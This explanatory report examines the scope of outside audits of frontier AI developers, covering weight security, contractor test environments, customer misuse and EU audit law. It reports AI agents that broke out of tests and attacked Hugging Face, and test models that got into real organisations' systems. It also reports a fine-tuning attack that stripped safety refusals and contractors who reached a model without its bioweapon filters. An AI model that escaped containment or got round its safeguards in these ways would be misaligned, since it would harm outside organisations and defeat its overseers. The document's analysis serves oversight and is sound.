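### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google name

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight products for organisations, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, and two versions for government. Six of the eight come under all three of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and every criterion except processing integrity. That period ended less than two weeks before OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, so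 the report could not have covered the attack even if the test cluster had been in scope.

Anthropic's support pages list SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, and address consumer products separately. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes Claude for Enterprise and the API as running in Anthropic's SOC 2-assessed "production environment". This description doesn't establish whether the assessment also covers the environment where Anthropic trains models. The Texas certificate lasts until April 2029, by which time Anthropic will presumably have replaced every model it covers.

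Google's list of services covered by its ISO certifications and SOC reports, updated in July 2026, includes the Gemini app and Generative AI on Vertex AI, a service that gives businesses access to AI models. The list also includes services that customers can use to train their own models, but it doesn't mention DeepMind's research or the systems that train Gemini.

None of these public lists mentions model weights or research clusters, though auditors may still have examined them. A server needs a copy of the weights to answer customers, so an audit of who can log in to that server covers some of what protects that copy. Google's researchers may also share buildings, and therefore locks and guards, with its cloud business. But a thief needs only one copy, and a checkpoint on a research cluster may be more valuable than the model on sale.

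The full reports may give more detail on this, but they are harder to get than ISO certificates. OpenAI gives its SOC 2 report only to people with an account on its portal, Anthropic asks readers to request copies, and Google provides its SOC reports to customers on request. OpenAI publishes its ISO 27001 certificate, and Google's ISO 42001 certificate is in an international database. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records Anthropic's ISO 42001 certification but not its scope. Anthropic says its compliance framework under California law covers the protection of model weights, but its public list of certificates doesn't show whether an auditor has tested that protection.

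### What a frontier security audit would examine

The information security part of the audit that Brundage and colleagues propose raises different questions from an audit of an ordinary online service.

| Subject | Question about an online service | Question about a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Who can read customers' data? | Where is every copy of the weights, and would anyone notice one leaving? |
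| Insiders | Did a manager approve each employee's access? | What could an employee with approved access take or change without a colleague noticing? |
| Training infrastructure | Does someone review changes to the product's software? | Could someone tamper with the training data or a checkpoint? |
| Agents under test | Usually none | What can the agent reach, and who is watching it? |

The standard of proof also differs. If an auditor checks 25 former employees of a payroll company and finds that one kept access for an extra day, the company can fix the mistake and probably still get a good report. A single gap matters much more when a foreign intelligence service wants the model weights, or when hundreds of AI agents spend days looking for a way out of a test. An auditor of a frontier AI developer therefore has to check both whether staff followed the procedure and whether the control would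 stop a determined attacker. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information, under carefully controlled terms, with penetration testers they pay to try to break in.

Conventional audits could expand to cover some of this. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body that sets cloud security standards, tells auditors to confirm that a developer's independent audits cover its training environments and data pipelines, and to compare a full inventory of models with training job logs. It also says that model weights and checkpoints should carry digital signatures before deployment so that tampering can be detected.

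These guidelines would close much of the gap if auditors followed them, but none of the three developers' public lists mentions them. The guidelines call for independent audits at least once a year. Brundage and colleagues would instead combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and would automatically withdraw a finding once one of its main assumptions no longer held.

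### Tests in a contractor's environment

In 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google got into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability run by a contractor, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) covers the first three companies, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* covers Google, which confirmed its case after a newspaper report. All four companies attributed the incidents to a misconfigured test environment. Irregular accepted in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that models had unintentionally received internet access.

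Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape", and the distinction is fair. These models had a connection that they should never have had, so they didn't need to break out as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. An auditor would want to know who was responsible for checking for such connections.

The developers were partly responsible. Anthropic says it ran its models without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, although the models kept their safety training. Much of the protection for outsiders therefore depended on the isolation the contractor provided. In one OpenAI test, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Google described a similar coincidence. Either the developer or the contractor could have caught this by looking up the names.

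Nobody seems to have been watching the models closely enough to stop them at the time. Anthropic began reviewing records of its tests on 23 July, found all three of its incidents by the next day and notified Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Google's incidents happened in May, and Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. If Google found out then, about two months had passed since its incidents.

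OpenAI also describes an incident during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. An auditor can check in advance whether an evaluator has such monitoring and whether anyone responds to its alarms.

Audits of a developer and its contractor can both easily miss the contractor's test environment. The developer's SOC 2 report covers the products it sells. Anthropic says its tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data, which protected its customers but also gave an auditor focused on customers little reason to look there. If Irregular had a SOC 2 report, it would mainly concern Irregular's promises to its clients. The organisations that the models broke into were not clients of either company. Irregular's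 evaluations measured how well the models could hack, not how well Irregular contained them. All of this work could be done competently without anyone checking the test environment's internet connection.

The number of incidents is also hard to establish. Irregular later published findings from its internal investigation, but The Record reports that they did not include a total. An auditor at Google would see only Google's cases and would need Irregular's records to learn whether the same fault had recurred elsewhere. Google had thought its incidents did not require public disclosure because they did not harm the companies involved. That view is defensible for a single case, but if every developer took it, outsiders would not discover that the developers all shared a supplier with the same problem.

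The developers have since promised changes. Google says it worked with Irregular on the testing process, and The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* reports that Anthropic planned closer oversight of outside test environments. Cutting off the internet completely may not be an option. Irregular says models need access to it for a full test of their hacking abilities, according to Johnson (2026), in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Auditors would then have to examine what the contractor allows a model to reach and who supervises it. For Larkfield, the scope of such an audit might read:

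We examined every place where Larkfield's models run without their usual safeguards, including one contractor's test environment. Larkfield must approve that environment before each test, and the contractor must isolate and monitor it. We inspected the work of both. A second contractor refused us access, so we did not examine it.

Suppliers can also expose a model to unauthorized users. Outsiders gained access to Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted to selected users. Tom's Hardware traces this to a breach at Mercor, an Anthropic supplier, and traces that breach to an earlier one at LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models. It also repeats an allegation, reported by TechCrunch, that fake security credentials from a company called Delve led to the LiteLLM breach. The outsiders apparently used the model without taking its weights, so an audit that looked only for stolen weights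 would have missed the problem. If the allegation is true, an auditor also can't safely accept a supplier's certificate without checking who issued it and on what evidence.

### Accredited firms and technical evaluators

Desai argues that the assurance profession has already solved part of this problem. Over several decades, it has developed standards for competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. She wants AI assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and accept independent reviews of their work. A firm that helped design a developer's safeguards would face questions about its objectivity if it later assessed them. Accreditation, where appropriate, would give outsiders another way to check an assessor's competence.

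Her own firm, Schellman, sells such services. It has already worked for one signatory of the White House Accord, Anthropic, which names Schellman as the certification body for its ISO 42001 certificate.

The Irregular incidents partly support her view. They resulted from network settings and human mistakes, which conventional auditors routinely examine. Irregular specialises in testing models, but its expertise in how they behave did not prevent the incidents. An accounting firm with no AI researchers could have asked who had confirmed that the test environment was offline, and requested the evidence.

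Conventional audit methods don't cover how models behave. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases when it realised it had broken into real services, so the company did not regard the incidents as misalignment. To check this, an assessor would have to read the records of what the model did, consider other reasons why it might have stopped, and perhaps recreate the situation several times. An auditor of controls could confirm that Google had filed an incident report but would have no good way to tell whether its explanation was right. Desai accepts the general point, writing that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, that assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

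Accreditation also does little to control what an audit covers. An accredited firm can follow every professional rule and still certify only the production environment if that is all the client asked it to examine.

Desai describes a joint offering from the company AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that developed SOC 2. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Assessors should learn more about how the agents behave than they would from SOC 2 alone, and quarterly tests suit a product that changes often. But the audited company still writes its own SOC 2 system description, so the arrangement doesn't by itself bring a training cluster into scope.

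Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work at AIUC, propose letting audit firms form consortia or hire subcontractors where they lack expertise, and accrediting auditors by specialty. For a frontier developer, an assurance firm could examine access records, supplier contracts and the isolation of test environments, while technical evaluators study what the models do. The consortium would have to decide in writing who inspects each contractor. Otherwise the assurance firm and the evaluators may each assume that the other has checked a test environment.

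## Whether customers' use and modified models are included

Outsiders rarely examine what customers do with a frontier model. OpenAI limited its first embedded assessments to training and internal use, and METR's four-company report from early 2026 covered agents that developers used themselves. In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which left out threats from people deliberately misusing the model. But specialists do test whether models would help someone make a biological weapon, three research groups have studied statistics on how people use Claude, and from 2027 EU law will require a yearly audit of at least part of ChatGPT.

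Developers also disclose little voluntarily about how their models are used. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40, and the use of models and its effects were among the subjects companies published least about.

### Safeguards, enforcement and harm

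Suppose a customer of Larkfield, an invented developer, uses Larkfield's model Alder to write messages that trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. An auditor of Larkfield's safeguards would test whether Alder refuses to write such messages or its filters block them. An auditor of enforcement would ask whether Larkfield noticed the customer and closed the account. An auditor of harm would try to find out how many pensioners lost money.

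The answers can differ widely. Alder may refuse every crude request but help a fraudster who splits the work into innocent-looking steps. Larkfield may close the account within a day, but the fraudster may open another. Or Alder may write everything the fraudster wants, and the banks may block the transfers. The answers also require different evidence. An auditor can test safeguards with only the model and its filters, but needs account records and staff decisions to judge enforcement. To measure harm, the auditor needs information from banks or victims that Larkfield doesn't have.

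| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | Publicly known outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own apps | Conversations, accounts and warnings from its filters | Tests of safeguards; studies of aggregate use; EU audits of ChatGPT's search function to come |
| API customers' products | Requests and answers, but not the rest of the product | Tests of the underlying model; none of use |
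| Cloud resellers | Whatever the contract allows | None of use |
| Customers whose data the developer doesn't keep | Requests only while it processes them | None of use |
| Classified government networks | Possibly nothing | None |
| Copies fine-tuned on the developer's service | The customer's training data, requests and answers | None of use |
| Open-weight copies | Only what others report | Tests of the released model and of deliberately modified versions; none of use |

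Most of the existing work concerns safeguards. The outside testers who tried GPT-5 with and without its protections studied what a customer could get from it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. That chapter is the part of the report most relevant to customer misuse.

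A test of safeguards also has to check where they are switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had to correct an earlier risk report after finding that its bioweapon filters were missing from platforms its contractors used. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) mentions a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, that the company didn't notice for eleven months. During that time, a test of the ordinary Claude app could have found every filter working.

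In another failure on the same platforms, a few people at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models for things outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day, but the flaw had been there for several weeks and Anthropic found it only after an outside tip. Audits can easily leave out contractors because they are neither staff nor customers.

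### The developer's own apps

A developer can see more in its own chat app than anywhere else downstream. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes testing the company's usage policy with outside experts and regularly updating its methods of detecting misuse. Anthropic also publishes cases of misuse, and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and estimates how much faster, wider or deeper attackers could work with Claude than without it. Anthropic thinks the larger danger is attackers moving faster through every stage of a break-in, and that commentators worry too much about AI finding software flaws at scale. OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024.

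These reports are good evidence that some enforcement takes place, but not of how well it works, because a developer can only report the attackers it caught, and Anthropic presents only some of those. If next year's report had twice as many cases, misuse might have doubled or Anthropic might have become better at spotting it. The cases in the September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. A reader can't tell whether attackers got less out of the stronger Mythos-class models or Anthropic missed attackers who used them.

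An auditor could fill much of this gap by checking figures that don't identify anyone: how many accounts the filters flagged, how many of those a person reviewed, how many the company closed, and how long each step took. No outsider is known to have checked such figures at a frontier developer.

External reviews are least likely to cover cyberattacks. These feature heavily in Anthropic's misuse reports, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that offensive cyber use has no chapter, rating or threshold in the company's risk report, although it influenced Anthropic's decisions on monitoring, data retention and the security of model weights. METR has reviewed two chapters of that report, and SecureBio is reviewing a third. Reviewers who work chapter by chapter can cover every chapter thoroughly without assessing the risk that customers will use Claude for cyberattacks.

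Anthropic also publishes figures on moderation, enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it. The first report covers May to December 2025. These are the company's own figures. The DSA requires independent audits only for the largest services, and ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to reach that category.

### The audit of ChatGPT under EU law

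The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function alone, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

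OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce the risks the service poses to society, including illegal content, effects on minors, harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and threats to elections. An outside auditor must examine the service every year. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) explains that the auditors check whether the risk assessments and the measures taken in response are adequate. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

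This audit comes closer to examining harm in use than anything METR or Apollo Research has agreed to do. If OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT has little effect on distressed teenagers, the auditor would have to ask what evidence supported this and whether the company's protections for minors match the risk. The auditor wouldn't count the teenagers harmed, but would have to decide whether OpenAI had seriously tried to find out.

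It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties apply to the search function, which only a fraction of ChatGPT's users use. On a narrow reading that covers only search, the audit would exclude a teenager's hours-long conversation about self-harm if it never triggered a web search. But the Commission called ChatGPT as a whole a "hybrid service", and Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems. The narrow reading would also be hard to apply, since one conversation can move in and out of search. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many of these questions to remain open until the Commission starts supervising the service.

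Even on a broad reading, the designation doesn't cover products that other companies build with OpenAI's models. A companion app that runs on the API would need its own designation, and therefore its own 45 million users. Audits also take time to become public. The Commission designated its first group of platforms in April 2023, and they published their first audit reports late in 2024. On a similar timetable, nobody outside OpenAI and the EU authorities would read an audit of ChatGPT before 2028.

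### Customer data at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access, except to customer data. Press accounts of the exception differ. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* say Anthropic may remove customer data from METR's publications, which would mean METR could see it. Reuters calls customer data "off limits". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's announcement at length, reports that staff may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

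Anthropic apparently doesn't share customer data with METR and can redact any that gets into a draft, as Punto Informatico also reports. Redaction still has a purpose because an assessor with access to internal tools could come across a customer's name or code in an incident record.

None of these descriptions defines customer data. If the term covers only customers' prompts, answers and identities, METR can still ask how many accounts Anthropic closed last month and why. If it also covers statistics derived from conversations, METR can't get that information either.

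Excluding customer data matters little for most of METR's work at Anthropic, which has been on automated research and on whether models might act against the company. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, which considered both internal and external use. The private material METR received included the unredacted report, an unredacted internal review of it, and sample data from alignment tests. None of that came from customers' conversations. METR's access would give much weaker support to a claim about customers. If Anthropic said that it catches most people who use Claude for fraud, an assessor barred from customer data would struggle to test that claim.

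### API customers

A developer sees the requests its API customers send but not how they use the answers. A legal research company might show Alder's answers directly to the public or have a solicitor check every word first, and the requests Larkfield receives could look identical in either case.

Developers' rules depend on customer practices they can't see. Anthropic's usage policy requires businesses that use Claude to advise consumers on matters such as law or health to have a qualified professional review the output. To enforce that rule properly, someone would have to visit the customer, or at least ask for its procedures and a sample of reviewed answers. A buyer can check its own supplier this way, but no published assessment of a frontier developer has included such checks for API customers generally.

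Contracts explain some of the reluctance, although they restrict less than one might expect. Anthropic's terms for sales to the US government through the reseller Carahsoft let customers keep the rights to what they submit, give them ownership of what Claude produces, and bar Anthropic from training models on either. None of these clauses by itself stops somebody from examining a conversation for evidence of misuse. The data processing agreement that comes with the order may impose tighter limits, and a developer would be in breach if it gave customers' files to an assessor that the agreement didn't allow. But the developer drafts its standard agreement and can add an assessor to the next version. Large customers may object, but that commercial difficulty is smaller than a legal prohibition would be.

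### Resellers and customers without logs

When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the cloud company may process the requests on its own servers. Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock platform that model developers can't see their prompts. In such cases the cloud company holds the records, so an audit of the developer alone would find very little about these customers.

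Other customers arrange for the developer to keep none of their text. The developer's filters can still screen each request, so the safeguards may be as strong as they are for other customers. But once the developer has deleted the text, nobody can check what the filters missed. It is also harder to spot a customer who spreads a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests.

Anthropic has decided that this is too risky for its strongest models. A Hacker News discussion started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes Anthropic's policy of keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, on "both first- and third-party surfaces", which would include cloud resellers. Anthropic promises not to use the data for training or for anything unrelated to safety.

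The policy weakens the argument that a developer can't see this traffic, since Anthropic changed its terms when it thought the danger justified doing so. But the change reduces customers' privacy. One commenter in the discussion pointed out that a company that lets an AI agent work on its software may in effect be sending Anthropic its entire codebase, and objected that Anthropic promises deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases".

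A thirty-day retention period also suits year-round assessors better than annual auditors. An assessor who works inside the company all year could draw a small sample every month. An auditor who arrives on 15 October for an annual audit would find ordinary traffic only from mid-September onward, and would have to rely on whatever the company had chosen to keep from the other eleven months.

### Government and classified use

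Some government use is like any other business use. The Texas certificate for Claude, for example, covers the security of ordinary commercial products but not what officials do with them.

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said the agencies were already using them in classified environments. Anthropic had designed these models to refuse less often when handling classified material. Tests of the public Claude models therefore can't establish how the Claude Gov models' safeguards behave or how the agencies use them.

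Whether Anthropic can see this use depends on arrangements that are not public. It might receive no records from an isolated network. An outside assessor would need a security clearance and the agency's permission, and could probably publish almost nothing. There is a fair case for leaving this work to government bodies that already have access, such as inspectors general. But a developer's audit should then list classified deployments as a category among its exclusions, even if the auditor can't describe them. Otherwise, a statement like "We examined how customers use Claude" would suggest that the auditor knows far more than it does.

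### Fine-tuned copies and open-weight models

Customers can often fine-tune a model on the developer's service. The developer can then screen the training data and monitor later requests, so it sees about as much as with any other API customer. But it can't assume that the original model's safeguards have survived. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. This removed much of the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, but to a lesser extent.

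Developers have improved their screening since that result, but it still shows why an auditor who has tested Alder can't vouch for five hundred customised versions of it. Testing all of them would be impractical, but the auditor could test the service that makes them by submitting its own harmful training data and checking what gets through the screening.

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but it is hard to find out what everyone else does with it. The developer has no logs of that use to share, and it can't close a user's account or take back a copy. Users can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

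Most of the useful work therefore has to happen before release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then compared the results with those of o3, a closed model already on sale. OpenAI concluded that even the modified gpt-oss fell short of the "High" level in its safety framework. METR lists a review of the experiments' methods among its work, with its recommendations and OpenAI's response.

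This is the closest thing to an audit of downstream modification that any developer has allowed. The examiners don't need to find every modified copy if they can estimate how dangerous the worst one might be. But the estimate depends on which modifications OpenAI's staff thought of, and better training methods may appear after release, when the weights are already public. It also doesn't cover more common harms, such as fraud or sexual images of real people, which don't require an exceptionally capable model.

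### How responsibility passes to the next company

Developers use contracts and documentation to set requirements for the companies that use their models. A usage policy forbids certain uses. A model card, which the developer publishes with a model, describes the model's abilities, tests and limits. In the card for Llama 4, an open-weight model from April 2025, Meta tells developers to deploy the model only as part of a system with additional safeguards and to run safety tests for their particular application. Meta also supplies filters they can use.

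This division of work makes sense because Meta can't know whether somebody will use Llama 4 in a children's game or a tool for chemists, and the two need different protections. But the card describes no way for Meta to find out whether a company installed any safeguards. Meta's usage policy asks people to report violations, so enforcement depends largely on those reports.

EU law passes on responsibility in a more precise way. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a downstream modifier normally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original:

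modification compute > original training compute ÷ 3

Larkfield's model Rowan took 10^26 FLOP, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If Larkfield released Rowan's weights, a modifier would have to use more than about 3.3×10^25 FLOP to cross the one-third threshold. That is over three times the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15% of such a model's compute would cost around $15 million, so a third would cost roughly $33 million.

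If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk this is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24, and for other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22. A company that uses 5×10^24 FLOP to modify Rowan therefore stays below the cutoff if it knows Rowan's total compute, but exceeds it if it can't find or estimate that total. Larkfield could prevent this by publishing the figure.

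The test makes sense as a way of finding companies that are effectively building a new model. Hardly anyone else should have to produce the documentation that EU law requires of a model developer, and even a modifier that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes, unless the model poses systemic risk. But the test is far too coarse to identify dangerous modifications. Training on Qi and colleagues' ten examples used a negligible fraction of the original compute. If one company used 20% of Rowan's original compute to modify it and a second used another 20% to modify the result, neither would cross the threshold alone, but the final model would be very different from the one Larkfield tested.

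The original developer's audit may cover only the model it released. Its terms make the customer responsible for what follows, and the law treats almost every modifier as too small to count as a model developer. Other laws may still apply to the modifier's product, especially in fields such as medicine. But making customers responsible does not mean that anyone checks how they use or modify the model.

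A partial remedy is to borrow from SOC 2 reports, which list the controls a company expects of a supplier excluded from the audit. An audit of Larkfield could list every safeguard that its safety case relies on customers to provide. If Larkfield considers Alder safe for medical advice only because a doctor reviews each answer, a hospital would know that it had to provide that review, and a regulator would know to ask the hospital about it.

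### Studying use without reading conversations

Privacy is the most serious reason for keeping outsiders away from customer data. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and few expect a stranger from an evaluation company to read those conversations. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* names privacy as a crucial obstacle to understanding how people use the company's models, along with the number and variety of uses.

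Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of how people use Claude. A researcher wrote a question, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for. Claude answered it for every conversation in the study, and software grouped the answers into categories. The researchers saw only the categories and the share of conversations in each, so they could study use without reading the conversations. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

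Anthropic could review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information, and material that might help people break its rules, but otherwise had no say over the findings. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential tasks, most often when they wanted professional guidance on subjects such as law or money. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

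These findings help an auditor decide what to examine. For example, if many people rely on Claude for legal advice, the quality of that advice deserves attention. But the findings don't amount to an audit, because none of the three teams set out to check a claim about safeguards or enforcement against a standard.

The coverage was also narrow. According to the appendix, Anthropic drew about 250,000 conversations for each team, all from people on its Free, Pro and Max plans. It included no data from API customers or from the Team and Enterprise plans. METR's sample of coding sessions came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Requiring consent is a good answer to the privacy objection in a study of productivity, but it would work badly in a study of crime because fraudsters have good reason to decline.

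A random sample of 250,000 conversations is large enough to study common behaviour but too small to detect rare harm reliably. If one conversation in a million contributed to something very serious, the sample would have only about a 22% chance of including one. An auditor would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If the auditor found none in the 250,000, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in a million, at 95% confidence. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that would be 1,200 a week.

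Misclassification makes this worse. If Claude wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in a thousand as dangerous, the sample would produce about 250 false alarms and, on average, 0.25 real cases. Somebody would have to read the conversations to tell them apart, which the method prevents. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch. It had the researchers test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but people in that collection use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

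Anthropic also removed or altered some of the categories that revealed misuse. It shared most of them but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers what it had changed and why. Withholding the categories was sensible for data it was about to publish, but they would be the most useful part of the data for an auditor of safeguards. An audit would therefore need different terms from a public research programme.

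Sampled logs are better for judging enforcement. An auditor could read a few hundred cases in which the developer had already flagged an account, with names removed, on the developer's premises and under a duty of confidentiality. If the auditor read 300 randomly chosen decisions and disagreed with 15, the developer's error rate would be about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. This useful finding would require reading very few conversations, most of which the developer's staff would already have read.

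Some customers will reasonably object that they agreed to let the developer's safety team see their data, not an outsider. But developers don't use conversations only to check for misuse. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists Anthropic's own products among the sources of its training data. A developer that can explain to its users why it trains on some of their conversations can probably explain why an auditor bound to secrecy may read a few hundred of them.

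Reviewing flagged cases won't show an auditor what the filters miss. To test for that, the auditor could open its own accounts, behave like a fraudster or a hacker, and see how long the accounts stay open. The developer's management would have to know about the test, but the staff who review accounts should not. The test would involve no customer data, and it would work on a reseller's platform or a service that keeps no logs. It would cover only the tricks the auditor thought of, and the auditor would have to make sure that nothing it obtained could hurt anyone.

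An auditor can learn little about harm from logs or test accounts. If a scam succeeds, the victim's bank may know within days while the developer never hears of it. Incident reports could give the developer some of this information. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but they can report only the incidents they know about. Larkfield could require its API customers to tell it within a few days when its model contributes to a serious injury or a large fraud, and to impose the same duty on their own customers. An auditor could then compare Larkfield's list with court records, news coverage and complaints to regulators. If a case was in the news but not on the list, the auditor could trace it through the contracts to find out who should have reported it.

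## Access, withheld material and control over publication

The terms of an audit can make it much narrower than its stated scope. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, invites an outside firm to examine "all safeguards on all models". Larkfield chooses the firm, gives it two weeks, withholds the source code, limits interviews to nine employees it has named, and checks the draft for confidential material. Each condition has an ordinary justification, and the scope statement at the front of the report stays the same. But in practice the firm may have read only some documents about one model and published only the findings Larkfield didn't object to.

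In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised terms that would prevent much of this. Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried in The Indian Express. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and promised evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", and that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins. Agreeing on these beforehand is sensible, but it differs from employee-like access, because an employee who notices something odd can usually look into it without renegotiating a contract.

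### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Both companies choose their own assessors. At OpenAI, Mother Jones reports, the company in many cases also approves each member of the assessor's team. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and let it use them for free. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive the loss of any developer's goodwill. But it can't do its work without access, which developers control. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

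A developer can influence what an assessor writes even when it doesn't pay the assessor. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The Indian Express reports that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

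Other assessors have commercial interests. Apollo Research, a public benefit corporation, also offers Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI coding agents, according to *About Apollo*. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Readers of the assessments should know about both, though neither shows bias.

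A common objection to this system is that developers can shop for lenient auditors without anyone being dishonest. Suppose five competent firms could audit the developer Larkfield, and three would call a gap in its monitoring serious while two would call it minor. Larkfield reads the firms' earlier reports and hires one of the two. That firm reports what it believes, but the public gets a milder report than most experts would have written. Over time, the stricter firms may notice that they are losing work and soften their judgments.

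METR's record at Anthropic is some evidence against the objection. In its unfavourable review of May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's use of a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other assessor.

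One case doesn't settle the question, because a developer has a reason to hire a known critic if it wants people to believe its safety claims, but not if it only has to satisfy the White House Accord's provision on outside evaluators.

Reuters describes three tiers of assessor in Anthropic's system. First-tier assessors carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is the only assessor in the third tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Starting cautiously with an unfamiliar organisation is reasonable, but this arrangement also gives the reviewer an incentive to write a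 favourable review, because Anthropic decides on the promotion after reading it.

### Staff and time

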